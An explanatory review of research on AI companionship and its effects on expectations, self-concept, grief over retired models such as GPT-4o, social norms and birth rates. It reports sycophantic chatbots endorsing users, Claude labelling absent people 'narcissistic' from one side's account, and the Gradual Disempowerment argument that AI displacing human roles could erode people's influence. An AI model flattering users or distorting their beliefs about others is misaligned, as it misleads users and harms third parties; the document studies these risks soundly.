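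According to UBC Blogs' *How AI Chatbots Create Artificial Intimacy*, a 2025 survey by Brigham Young University found that 19% of American adults had chatted with an AI romantic partner. Of those, 21% preferred communicating with AI to engaging with a real person, which would be about 4% of all adults. The survey doesn't show whether the chatbot produced that preference or attracted people who already found dating miserable. Joi AI, a chatbot company with an obvious interest in the result, reported a much higher figure from its own survey, that 80% of Generation Z would marry an AI.

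### Losing social skills, or practising them

If people expect less friction, they may also become worse at handling it. According to Neuroscience News, Cheng and colleagues are concerned about the loss of "social friction", the disagreement and perspective-taking that people need to mature morally. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people who talk to others less often, or less deeply, may get less practice at giving support as well as receiving it. A chatbot doesn't have bad days at work, so its user doesn't have to notice that something is wrong, ask about it and listen to the answer.

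People can also practice with AI, as they did in the experiments on comforting someone and negotiating at work. But to rehearse a disagreement, they have to choose a chatbot that pushes back. People looking for comfort are unlikely to do that, and most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' fifth study preferred the chatbot that agreed.

The evidence for a loss of skill is mostly indirect. The people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, so they had as much opportunity to practise, and their intellectual humility was about the same. An adult with 40 years of practice at conversation would be unlikely to lose the skill in three weeks anyway. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that heavy AI users get less practice at asking for help, which is a small social skill, but it did not test whether they had become worse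 at it.

A better test would measure social skills directly. Researchers could ask strangers to rate how well someone listens, or ask friends how that person handles a disagreement, before and after a year of using an AI companion. Self-reports would be a poor substitute because people might overrate their social skills, just as Cheng and colleagues' participants became more confident that they were right after a chatbot endorsed them.

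### Adolescents

A change in expectations would matter most for adolescents, but there is little evidence about them. The main experiments on expectations and conflict recruited adults. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were 38 on average and had learned what to expect from a friend long before chatbots could hold a conversation.

*What Happens When AI Always Tells Children They Are Right?* (2026), an article by the online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, explains why children might be more affected. Children learn to accept being wrong through everyday experience with family, friends, teachers and teammates, and a chatbot that always agrees would not teach them this. The argument is plausible, but it is not evidence that children who use chatbots are worse at taking criticism.

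Surveys show that some teenagers take personal matters to AI. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a finding that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for personal support. Cheng and colleagues cite a finding that nearly a third of teenagers have talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. The survey questions differed, and neither figure shows what those teenagers now expect of their friends. The experiment by Kim and colleagues did study adolescents, but it measured only their first impressions of a chatbot.

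The effect could be larger or smaller on adolescents than on adults. A 13-year-old has had fewer close friendships, so a chatbot could do more to shape their idea of what a friend does. But most teenagers spend their days among classmates, siblings and teachers who correct them, while a widowed adult who works from home may hear far less disagreement.

Young people who grow up with chatbots will also be harder to study. Researchers can ask a 40-year-old who confides in AI whether friends seem less understanding than they did before. Someone who has confided in AI since age ten has no earlier standard to compare with, and could sincerely answer that nothing has changed.

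## Does AI companionship change how people understand themselves?

A short conversation with a chatbot can slightly shift how people describe their own personality. People in long relationships with AI companions report much larger changes, such as coming to terms with a trauma or leaving a religion. But researchers can't verify these changes, because nobody measured how these people saw themselves before the relationships began.

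### Three ideas about the self

In psychology, a person's self-concept is their beliefs about who they are, such as "I'm shy" or "I'm good with money". These beliefs affect what people do even when the beliefs are wrong. Someone who believes they are outgoing is more likely to look for a job in sales, so a chatbot that changed this belief could affect their career without changing their temperament.

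Narrative identity is the self understood as a story that a person tells and revises with others. A woman who dropped out of university at 20 might describe leaving as a failure or an escape. If her sister keeps saying that it took courage, courage may become part of her story.

Self-expansion means growing by including someone close in one's sense of self. A man who marries a keen sailor may learn to sail, adopt some of her opinions and feel proud of her promotion almost as if it were his own. According to self-expansion theory, people seek close relationships partly to grow in this way.

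Researchers need different evidence to study each idea. A personality questionnaire can detect a change in self-concept, but it would miss a change in how the woman tells the story of leaving university. To detect that, researchers would have to hear her tell the story at least twice.

### Telling a chatbot your story

*Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025), a work of philosophy, compares confiding in a chatbot with keeping a diary. Both help people put their experiences into words, but a chatbot also asks questions and suggests interpretations. It may therefore have more influence on someone who is lonely and has nobody else to offer a different interpretation.

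People don't accept every description of themselves. Self-verification theory holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because this keeps their sense of self coherent. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) applies the theory to AI that helps people with cognitive reframing, a therapy technique in which someone replaces a harsh thought about themselves with a more constructive one. Reframed thoughts seemed like the users' own when they fitted the users' values and felt attainable. Earlier research suggests that people can find it eerie or threatening to their autonomy when an AI attributes thoughts to them that they don't recognise.

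If the theory is right, a chatbot will more easily confirm someone's self-image than change it. That would be a problem for a man convinced that nobody could love him, since a sycophantic chatbot might agree.

A chatbot's agreement doesn't seem to inflate people's general opinion of themselves, at least not quickly. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on how far people rated themselves above others. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single conversation made people more convinced that they had been right in a particular quarrel. A chatbot may therefore change how someone recounts one episode of their life well before it changes their overall view of themselves.

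In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues, most of whom work at Google Research, warn that people who consistently ask AI for guidance instead of reflecting may, over time, come to distrust their own intuition and feel that their lives are less their own. This is plausible, but the paper reviews other research and doesn't measure such a decline. By contrast, one participant in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who used AI to handle difficult conversations, said AI helped her see things clearly and led to "a process of self-reconciliation".

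### Trying out identities in private

A chatbot lets people try out an identity without their friends or family finding out. On Character.AI, users can choose a character to talk to and also invent a persona for themselves. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), an analysis of users' online posts, describes personas called "self-inserts", which combine the user's real identity with fictional traits. For example, a shy student could play a quick-witted version of himself.

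However, the student only partly controls how the character responds to him. The character's creator wrote its personality, and users believe that other people's conversations shape it too. One user suspected that strangers' fantasies had trained the characters to be domineering. Whether or not this user was right, someone trying out a new identity may get a response that reflects other people's tastes.

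A chatbot's usual manner can also spoil a role-play. *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) describes a young woman from a family that favoured males. She wanted to know how it would feel to be loved just for being male, so she played a spoiled son and asked a chatbot to play a mother who adored him and neglected her daughters. It didn't work because the chatbot kept playing the mother as fair and kind to everyone.

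Some people say that AI helped them understand a part of themselves they had struggled to explain. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in close relationships with AI companions. Eight mentioned without being asked that they were autistic or had ADHD. Two said that AI had helped them identify this, and three that it had helped them understand it. Such a discovery can change how people see their past, since someone who always thought they were lazy may now have another explanation for unfinished work. But these are people's own accounts, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its users might encourage someone to adopt a label that doesn't fit.

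Private exploration may matter most to young people, who are still working out who they are. A gay teenager with hostile parents could come out to a chatbot first and find out how that feels. This might make it easier to tell a friend later, or make telling anyone else seem less urgent. The interviews don't help much with this question because they were with adults who had an established relationship with a companion.

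Denton and colleagues cite research on American and Hong Kong adolescents suggesting that those who confide only in chatbots may feel less meaning, purpose and connection to the world. Confiding in chatbots could cause this, but adolescents who already felt disconnected would also be less likely to have a person to confide in.

### Becoming more like the chatbot

The best evidence of a measured change in self-concept comes from *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 92 American adults rated how well each of 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100, then talked to GPT-4o for nine minutes on average and rated themselves again. The researchers randomly assigned half to personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and half to impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular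 online.

To find out what the participants might be moving towards, the researchers had GPT-4o complete the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged the results. Participants' own ratings of the chatbot closely matched these averages, so the questionnaire seems to have captured how the chatbot came across to them. The researchers then added up the differences between each participant's self-ratings and the chatbot's on all 20 traits.

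| Topic of conversation | Average gap per trait before | Average gap per trait after | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 20.9 points | 19.2 points | 0.22 SD |
| Impersonal | 22.7 points | 21.9 points | 0.09 SD (could be chance) |

The first two columns of figures are the study's totals divided by 20. People who discussed personal topics moved towards the chatbot by slightly less than two points per trait. Of these 46 people, 33 had not noticed any change in how they saw themselves. Only 13 of the 1,919 conversational turns mentioned any of the traits, so the chatbot rarely, if ever, produced the shift by telling people what they were like.

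Two points is small compared with how much people's answers ordinarily vary. Across both groups, participants' self-ratings rose or fell by about eight points per trait between the two questionnaires, and most of these changes cancelled out or had nothing to do with the chatbot.

Something other than the chatbot's personality may also have caused the shift. The study had no comparison group that thought about personal topics without a chatbot. Imagining a life without money worries might make anyone feel more cheerful, and if GPT-4o also rates itself as cheerful, people would appear to become more like it. All the participants also talked to the same chatbot. A stronger test would give some people a cheerful chatbot and others a gloomy one, and check whether each group became more like its own chatbot.

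People influence each other in the same way. Li and colleagues based their design on an earlier experiment in which two people's self-concepts converged during a single conversation. But human friends differ from one another, so they influence people in different ways, while millions of people may talk to the same model. Among the participants who discussed personal topics, self-descriptions became about 5% more alike. The statistical test behind this result treated all 1,035 possible pairs of 46 people as independent evidence, which overstates the finding's certainty.

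The shift may disappear within the hour. Li and colleagues describe it as a short-term change in state. They think it could accumulate, because research on conversations between people suggests that such shifts can build up and carry over to later occasions. In their experiment, longer conversations were associated with larger shifts, but they don't claim that length was the cause. Denton and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of what "sustained engagement" with AI does to people, but each participant had only one conversation.

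People may also pick up a chatbot's wording. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took turns with a partner to name pictures and tended to adopt the partner's words, more so when the partner was a machine. Other researchers found that people who wrote with an AI assistant drifted towards its content and style, which made their writing more alike. In both cases, people were doing a task with the machine, and the effect may not carry over to how they talk with other people.

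A few users say that what they learn from communicating with AI's help carries over. One person in *From Content to Strategy* had "absorbed those lessons" and could now handle similar situations without AI. Another sounded like a good communicator when using AI and wondered, "is that really me?" A third sometimes felt that their partner was dating the AI instead of them. The first had gained a skill, while the other two felt that people were responding to somebody else. The difference may depend on whether people can still communicate well without the chatbot.

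### Becoming someone's partner

A relationship with an AI companion can also become part of who someone is. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who used AI socially, three quarters of them through general-purpose chatbots. To show how much they and their companion overlapped, participants chose one of seven pairs of circles, ranging from separate to almost completely overlapping. They also answered questions about how useful the AI was, how enriching and close the relationship felt, and whether the AI could have experiences such as joy or fear.

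A statistical method sorted people into five groups with similar answers. All ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Group | Share of users | Overlap with the AI | Usefulness as a motive | Belief that the AI can feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8% | 1.00 | 4.56 | 1.13 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27% | 2.28 | 5.40 | 1.69 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22% | 3.38 | 5.21 | 3.43 |
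| Intimate-casual | 36% | 4.58 | 6.23 | 3.36 |
| Intimate-bonded | 7% | 5.69 | 6.95 | 3.94 |

The two groups that felt closest to their AI chatbot also valued its usefulness most. Sahandi and Banks take this as support for self-expansion theory, in which people receive a partner's affection and also take on their abilities and knowledge. People didn't have to believe that the AI had feelings to see it as part of themselves. Even in the group that felt closest, the average belief that it had feelings was just below the midpoint of the scale.

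However, the survey measured overlap rather than growth. Participants answered it only once, on average about a year and a half after meeting their companion, so it can't show whether anyone's sense of self had changed since then. The groups also differed in overlap partly because the researchers used overlap to form them. Group membership explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, so any growth doesn't seem to have improved participants' social lives much in general.

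Psychologists have measured self-expansion more directly in human relationships. In the 1990s, Arthur Aron and colleagues repeatedly asked students to say who they were and found that those who fell in love during the study began to describe themselves in more varied ways. The same method would work for new users of AI companions.

None of the 13 people in *Large Language Lovers* had set out to find a romantic partner, and the new role often surprised them. Several had started by using the chatbot for job applications, work advice or creative writing. Some dated the relationship from the moment the chatbot suddenly called them "wife" or "husband", and they then had to decide whether they considered themselves married.

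Being a wife or husband is usually a public role, which friends and relatives confirm when they invite the couple to dinner or ask one spouse about the other. An AI relationship gets less of this recognition. One participant told their adult children that they used AI for business. Others had told friends or family, with mixed results, and four of the five who had human partners had told those partners. Online communities provide some of the missing recognition. Lee and colleagues also studied the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which has more than 75,000 members. People in the communities they worked with disliked the word "user" because they felt it diminished their relationships.

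Participants described large benefits. Three mentioned developing as a person, three mentioned working through trauma, and one said the relationship had helped them "to be more social with humans". One participant had left a religion and attributed this to the companion's influence. These accounts are detailed and may well be true, but they come from people who were still committed enough to discuss their companion with researchers for an hour or more. People who had tried an AI relationship and found it empty would be hard to recruit from the same communities. Participants had also been with their companions for only ten months on average, and many people feel transformed after ten months in a relationship with a human.

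### When Replika changed

People's reactions to losing a companion are evidence of how much it meant to them. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic roleplay worldwide. Companions that had flirted back began replying "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

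*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 posts from Replika forums on Reddit before the update with 9,721 posts from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Posts with phrases suggesting poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%). The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad, and 40 of them were about losing the companion altogether.

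Some of the anger was ordinary consumer anger. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number of posts that suggested poor mental health. Forums attract people with a complaint, so the figures don't measure how the average Replika user felt.

De Freitas and colleagues explain the grief as a response to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. People judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by their character and how they treat others. A companion that suddenly rejected its partner could therefore seem to be gone, even if it kept its name and appearance.

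To test this, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. On a 100-point scale of mourning, users who imagined that their companion had turned cold scored 51, and those who imagined no change scored 8. The score was 39 among users who imagined a cold companion but were also offered a way back to the old version. In another experiment, 302 users imagined either no change or an improvement. Mourning was 14 with no change, 21 when the companion understood language better, and 40 when it had become so capable that it was in love with over 600 other users.

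These experiments show that people care about more than how well the software works. But participants were predicting how they would feel, and they might have got used to the new version. "Identity discontinuity" refers to the companion's identity, not the user's, and someone can mourn a companion deeply without becoming less sure of who they are.

### When OpenAI retired GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. After protests, OpenAI brought it back within days as an option for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and did so. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it on a given day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was still hundreds of thousands of people.

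Users who objected called the newer models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest, which used the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes.

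In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag until the end of March 2026 and used a language model to sort 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship, 31% mentioned its manner or the quality of its replies, and 29% mentioned users' rights. Only 11% mentioned personal help and shared history, but nearly two thirds of those posts also mentioned the relationship. For these people, working with GPT-4o for a long time seems to have helped make it a companion.

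Both studies counted posts from campaigners. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each. Campaigners write such posts to persuade a company, so they have a reason to make their grief sound as strong as possible. The posts are good evidence that some people formed a deep bond with a general-purpose chatbot, but they can't show how common such bonds were.

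A few people described the change as losing part of themselves. One respondent to Lee and colleagues' survey said it had taken away their ability to "self-manage" and disrupted a personal rhythm they had built. If a companion helps someone regulate their moods or organise their days, losing it may feel like losing a skill. Others were pleased with GPT-5, including one who found their companion clearer and "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

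Many people tried to save their companion by moving it elsewhere. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants kept long documents about its personality and their history together, and used them to recreate it on another company's model. Lai describes a similar response when the app Soulmate shut down. Users who thought their companion could move tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it was tied to that app grieved as if it had died.

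Such losses can be hard to come to terms with because it isn't clear whether the companion has gone. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls this grief ambiguous, since the software may still be available after the companion seems to have disappeared. For example, OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o remained available to software developers. But Wu notes that OpenAI withdrew the version that matched the one in ChatGPT on 17 February, and that the latest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. People who used that version were talking to an earlier GPT-4o than the one they had lost.

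People are often less sure who they are after a break-up. Self-expansion theory would predict this if losing a partner means losing part of oneself. The studies of Replika and GPT-4o did not test whether the same happens to people who lose an AI companion. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before withdrawing GPT-4o, so researchers could have asked its users to describe themselves during that time and again a month after the withdrawal.

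## How could private habits add up to a change in society?

Nobody has shown that AI companionship has changed a society's norms or institutions. The practice is recent, and most studies follow individual users for a few weeks. But small private effects could plausibly become social ones if they pushed many people the same way, changed how users treat their friends, or made a slightly embarrassing habit seem normal. The evidence on these possibilities comes mostly from theoretical models and from research on other subjects.

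### Many small shifts

Suppose that people's satisfaction with their social lives follows a bell curve, and call the bottom tenth "dissatisfied". If everyone's satisfaction then falls by 0.2 standard deviations, the same cutoff will be only 1.08 standard deviations below the average instead of 1.28, and the share of people below it will rise from 10% to about 14%. In a country of 50 million adults, about two million more people would count as dissatisfied.

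The 0.2 comes from the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one. It is not an estimate of AI's effect on a population. The illustration also assumes that everyone becomes less satisfied. If only one adult in ten did, the dissatisfied share would rise from 10% to 10.4%. It would rise by the same amount if half the population became less satisfied by 0.2 standard deviations and the other half more satisfied by 0.2. Small effects therefore matter to a society mainly when they reach a large share of people and don't cancel out.

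### People who don't use AI

What a chatbot tells its users about other people can affect those people, even if they never use it. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could give the user false beliefs, or that the user was handing moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI. They found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

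When users risked forming false beliefs, the beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. Claude sometimes called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. Other users asked it to write complete romantic messages, including the emojis and the best time to send them, and seem to have sent what it wrote. These habits can affect the other person too. A man may find his girlfriend colder without knowing that Claude told her he is a narcissist, and a woman who receives messages written by Claude is partly getting to know Claude instead of the sender.

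Most of these conversations probably did no harm. Across all subjects, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in about one conversation in 2,000, and had acted against their own values in about one in 5,500. Some users regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, since people who regret a message don't always tell the chatbot. The study also can't show what happened to the people who received these messages.

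Machines can influence how people treat each other even after the help ends. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to coordinate. Some had automatic help with steering or braking. The researchers followed the drivers over several rounds and after switching the help off, and detected effects on reciprocity that a measure of immediate performance would have missed. Friendship is very different from driving, but a chatbot that helps someone through one quarrel might also affect how they handle the next.

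### When a private habit becomes normal

*A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (Andrighetto and Vriens, 2022) defines a social norm as an informal rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who don't. A norm can therefore change even if nobody's private opinion does. For example, a man may hide his AI companion because he thinks his colleagues would laugh, when two of them are hiding theirs for the same reason. If the three found out about each other, they might stop hiding it without any of them changing their opinion of AI companions.

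In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a group's behavior can depend on who acts first. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must do something before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model can also illustrate how people might start talking openly about their AI companions.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must mention having an AI companion before they will too. The person with threshold 0 speaks first. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 are open about it. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still speak up, but no one else would, because everyone else would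 be waiting for at least two people.

In general, if *r(t)* is the share of people who have adopted a practice by time *t*, and *F(x)* is the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then:

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*

Adoption stops spreading when *F(r) = r*. The two groups of 100 have almost identical preferences, so a survey of private attitudes would show little difference between them, but one ends up with 100 adopters and the other with one. Similar countries could therefore end up with quite different customs around AI companions.

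Real groups are probably less fragile than this. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people sometimes act a little before or after reaching their threshold, and most of the unpredictability disappeared, especially in large groups. In the example, someone with a threshold of 2 might speak up after hearing only one other person, which would start the chain again. A country's attitude to AI romance is therefore unlikely to depend on one person, though a practice could still stall for a long time and then spread quickly.

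People also can't react to behaviour they don't see. A third of the British adults surveyed by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for company or support in the past year, but many of them may not know anyone else who has. Stigma that arose when the habit was rare could therefore persist after it becomes common, then fall quickly once people find out. There is little evidence so far that stigma is falling, except that fewer American teenagers call chatbots "creepy" than did two years earlier.

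### Children who grow up with it

A society's norms can change even if no adult changes their mind, because younger people replace older ones. If adult life lasts about 60 years, roughly a sixth of adults in ten years' time will be people who are children today. Those who had AI companions as children may see nothing odd about them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a controlled study by Nozawa and colleagues of children and robots at home. The robots could not talk, but they offered warmth and touch. Within days the children formed strong bonds with the robots, which comforted the children and made them feel secure while their mothers were away. The study doesn't show that the children came to prefer robots to people, or that the bond had any effect years later.

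Early familiarity might also lead to rejection. Jedlička points out that people who feel a machine is limiting their freedom may resist it, a response psychologists call reactance. A teenager whose parents used a talking toy to enforce bedtime might be less keen on AI company than one who discovered it alone at 15.

### One model and millions of people

Millions of people talk to the same few AI models, so small effects like the one on self-descriptions that Li and colleagues found are more likely to add up than to cancel out.

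A single decision can also affect all of a model's users at once. Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) reports that millions of Chinese people lost their AI boyfriends overnight because of government action. The loss led to many complaints on social media.

Users and models may influence each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a model learns opinions from people and repeats them back with added authority. People treat the model's answer as independent evidence, even though it includes their own opinions. The model then learns from their increased confidence, so the same evidence is counted repeatedly.

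In the mathematical version, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's view a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂. The group becomes locked into a false belief if:

*(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1*

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, so everyone can heavily discount what they hear and still end up confidently wrong. But people in this model never talk to each other. In reality, someone who learned from a chatbot that good partners never need time alone could hear otherwise from a sister. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking, and abilities that AI models acquire without human data, could counteract lock-in.

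They found some support in records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower, but in other cases it increased over time. A new version can also attract different users or prompt people to use it for different tasks, so the drops don't prove that anyone's beliefs had narrowed. The study also wasn't about relationships.

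The same model can also push people's opinions further apart. A sycophantic chatbot will tend to encourage a jealous person's suspicions and a trusting person's trust, and both may come to expect a good listener to agree with them.

### Could norms freeze?

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, argue that AI companionship could make it harder for norms to change. They reason that as AI companions make up more of the connections in a society's network of relationships, a smaller share of the influence on each person comes from other people. People then feel less social pressure to change, and the society's values may freeze, which they call "value lock-in".

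A father might make a joke about women drivers at dinner, and his daughter might tell him it isn't funny. If he makes the joke to a chatbot instead, it may play along. One missed objection hardly matters, but norms often change through many small objections like hers. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, attribute the rapid change in attitudes to smoking in public largely to informal disapproval, which smokers faced well before comprehensive bans. A smoker who spent most evenings with a chatbot would have faced less of that disapproval.

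Knox and colleagues think reduced human influence could also make people less inclined to help each other, because they would hear less about each other's suffering. It could let whoever controls the companions manipulate many people at once. The researchers present all of this as hypotheses for others to test, not as findings.

There are good reasons to doubt that norms would freeze. Pressure from other people also keeps old norms in place. A young woman whose relatives keep asking when she'll marry might find it easier to stay single if she spent less time with them. And if a few companies can change what millions of companions say, values might change faster than before, though the companies would choose how. Central control is a separate risk from frozen values, and could make freezing less likely.

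The effect also depends on how much human influence AI replaces. In the one-year study of Character.AI users, heavier users spent only slightly less time with other people, and it wasn't clear that the chatbots were the reason. Most people still hear plenty of objections from other people. The argument would be much stronger for a society in which people talked mostly with AI companions.

### Relationships in "Gradual Disempowerment"

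Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without human participation. If AI gradually takes over people's roles in them, people could lose influence over all three without any AI seizing power.

Culture here means beliefs and everyday practices as well as art. Until now, ideas could spread only through people. This limited the damage a harmful idea could do, because a community it ruined could no longer pass it on. AI systems that create and spread ideas could weaken that limit.

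In this argument, relationships matter mainly because they give people a reason to let AI into their lives. Few people can get unlimited affection and patience from others, but an AI can easily supply something like them. Societies also lack what Kulveit and colleagues call "cultural antibodies", the shared wariness that develops after experiencing a new danger. People have had very little time to learn about enchanting artificial partners, compared with decades for spam email.

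Kulveit and colleagues also expect network effects, meaning that AI becomes harder to avoid as more people use it. If much of social life runs through AI, people who refuse to use it may be left out. This seems less true of companions than of a messaging app that all of a person's friends use. Someone who refuses an AI companion loses little while their friends are free in the evening, but would lose more if those friends were all busy with companions of their own.

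Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version of their scenario in which AI companions take over many of the roles of colleagues, advisers, therapists and romantic partners. They say this isn't obviously bad in itself, but it would leave people less able to steer their culture. Their worry would therefore apply even if everyone were happy with their AI partner, and evidence that companions don't make people lonelier would not rule it out.

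The step from companionship to a loss of control is the weakest part of the argument. Someone with an AI partner can still vote, write songs and argue with the neighbours. They might do these things less if they had fewer human ties. The paper explains how people could lose influence this way, but it doesn't measure how much they would lose.

### Slopes, branches and jumps

Jedlička argued in August 2026 that gradual scenarios such as this one treat the public as onlookers. They include feedback that worsens the risks but omit feedback that would slow or reverse them. People notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means, and organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.

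As AI enters families, Jedlička expects some people to grow attached to it and defend it, while others resist. Countries with different laws and histories may also respond differently. Norms would then shift suddenly and sometimes reverse, instead of changing gradually in one direction. Recent events fit this prediction. ChatGPT users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, while China's government restricted AI companions.

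But almost any outcome would fit it, because Jedlička doesn't say how likely each branch is or what would lead to it. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. The critique is a good reason not to assume a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that gradual change is unlikely.

There is better evidence that norms often change in jumps. Andrighetto and Vriens describe an experiment in which groups had agreed on a name for an object, and researchers then added people who insisted on a different one. These people always changed the group's choice when they made up at least 25% of the group, and never did when they made up less. In another experiment, groups had to coordinate on one of two colours, and a model with a tipping point of 35% correctly predicted whether the group would switch in 23 of 24 cases.

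We can't predict from either figure when attitudes to AI companions might tip. Estimates of the tipping point from computer models range from 3% to 40%, and people care more about marriage than about the name of an object. The minority in the naming experiment also never wavered, so it would not be comparable to a quarter of adults who had only tried an AI companion.

Leibo and colleagues conclude from a range of research that societies often shift abruptly from one stable set of norms to another, though some norms hardly change for decades. Governments can help cause these shifts. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, so researchers could show that legalisation itself changed people's attitudes. If AI companionship follows this pattern, its use could grow steadily for years while norms seem fixed. AI romance could then quickly become either as ordinary as online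 dating or much less acceptable than it is now.

### Marriage and births

The boldest claims about AI companions concern marriage and births. *En China se han puesto de moda las novias IA* (Sanz, 2026) says that AI girlfriends are lowering China's birth rate. *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026) links the country's new rules on companions to its shrinking population. In *China targets chatbot romances as population crisis deepens* (2026), the policy researcher Matt Sheehan says that officials dislike the idea of chatbots taking people "out of the marriage market". These reports show what people fear, but they don't establish that chatbots have reduced marriages or births.

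The declines in population, marriages and births began too early for today's chatbots to have started them. China's population fell in 2025 for the fourth year in a row, according to The News International's *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens* (2026), so the decline began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. China's official figures show that marriages had already fallen from about 13.5 million in 2013 to 6.8 million in 2022, and annual births fell by almost half between 2016 and 2022. In the United States, the fertility rate has mostly been falling since 2007.

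Some Chinese people had AI companions before 2022, since Microsoft launched its chatbot XiaoIce there in 2014. But marriages were already about to fall, and XiaoIce was far worse at conversation than current models. The earlier trends show that modern chatbots didn't start the decline, and make it very unlikely that companions of any kind were the main cause before 2022. Companions could still have contributed since then.

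Here is a rough illustration of how large that contribution could be. About 2% of online American adults use AI for romantic chat. Suppose the same share of people who would otherwise have married gave up on marriage because of AI. The number of marriages would fall by 2% to 4%, depending on whether the people they would have married found someone else. If about 10% gave up, the fall would be 10% to 19%. That would be a serious social change, but still much smaller than the halving that had already happened in China.

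Recent birth figures can't settle whether AI companionship is lowering birth rates, because many couples meet years before they have a child. The parents of a baby born in 2025 may have met before either had heard of ChatGPT. The influence could also run the other way. Young people who can't afford a home or find a partner may turn to AI for romance, so AI companionship could grow as marriages fall without causing the decline.

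## If people prefer AI company, is anything lost?

People who give up friends for AI companions lose the company of someone who cares what happens to them, unless the AI has feelings, which nobody has yet shown. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters if the users are content, and about whether people who had nobody to begin with lose anything.

Symons and Sanwoolu (2025), in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, imagine a near future in which nobody feels lonely, AI companions have improved public health, and people are satisfied with them and choose them over human company. AI would have benefited people on almost every scale the trials used, so anyone who still thinks something is missing has to explain what it is.

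Few people seem to prefer AI company yet. In a survey of 750 people in the UK, 1 in 50 said they had chosen to spend time with an AI companion over a real person (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025). That choice doesn't mean they prefer AI in general, since most people would sometimes choose a quiet evening alone over seeing someone they know.

### "Nobody there"

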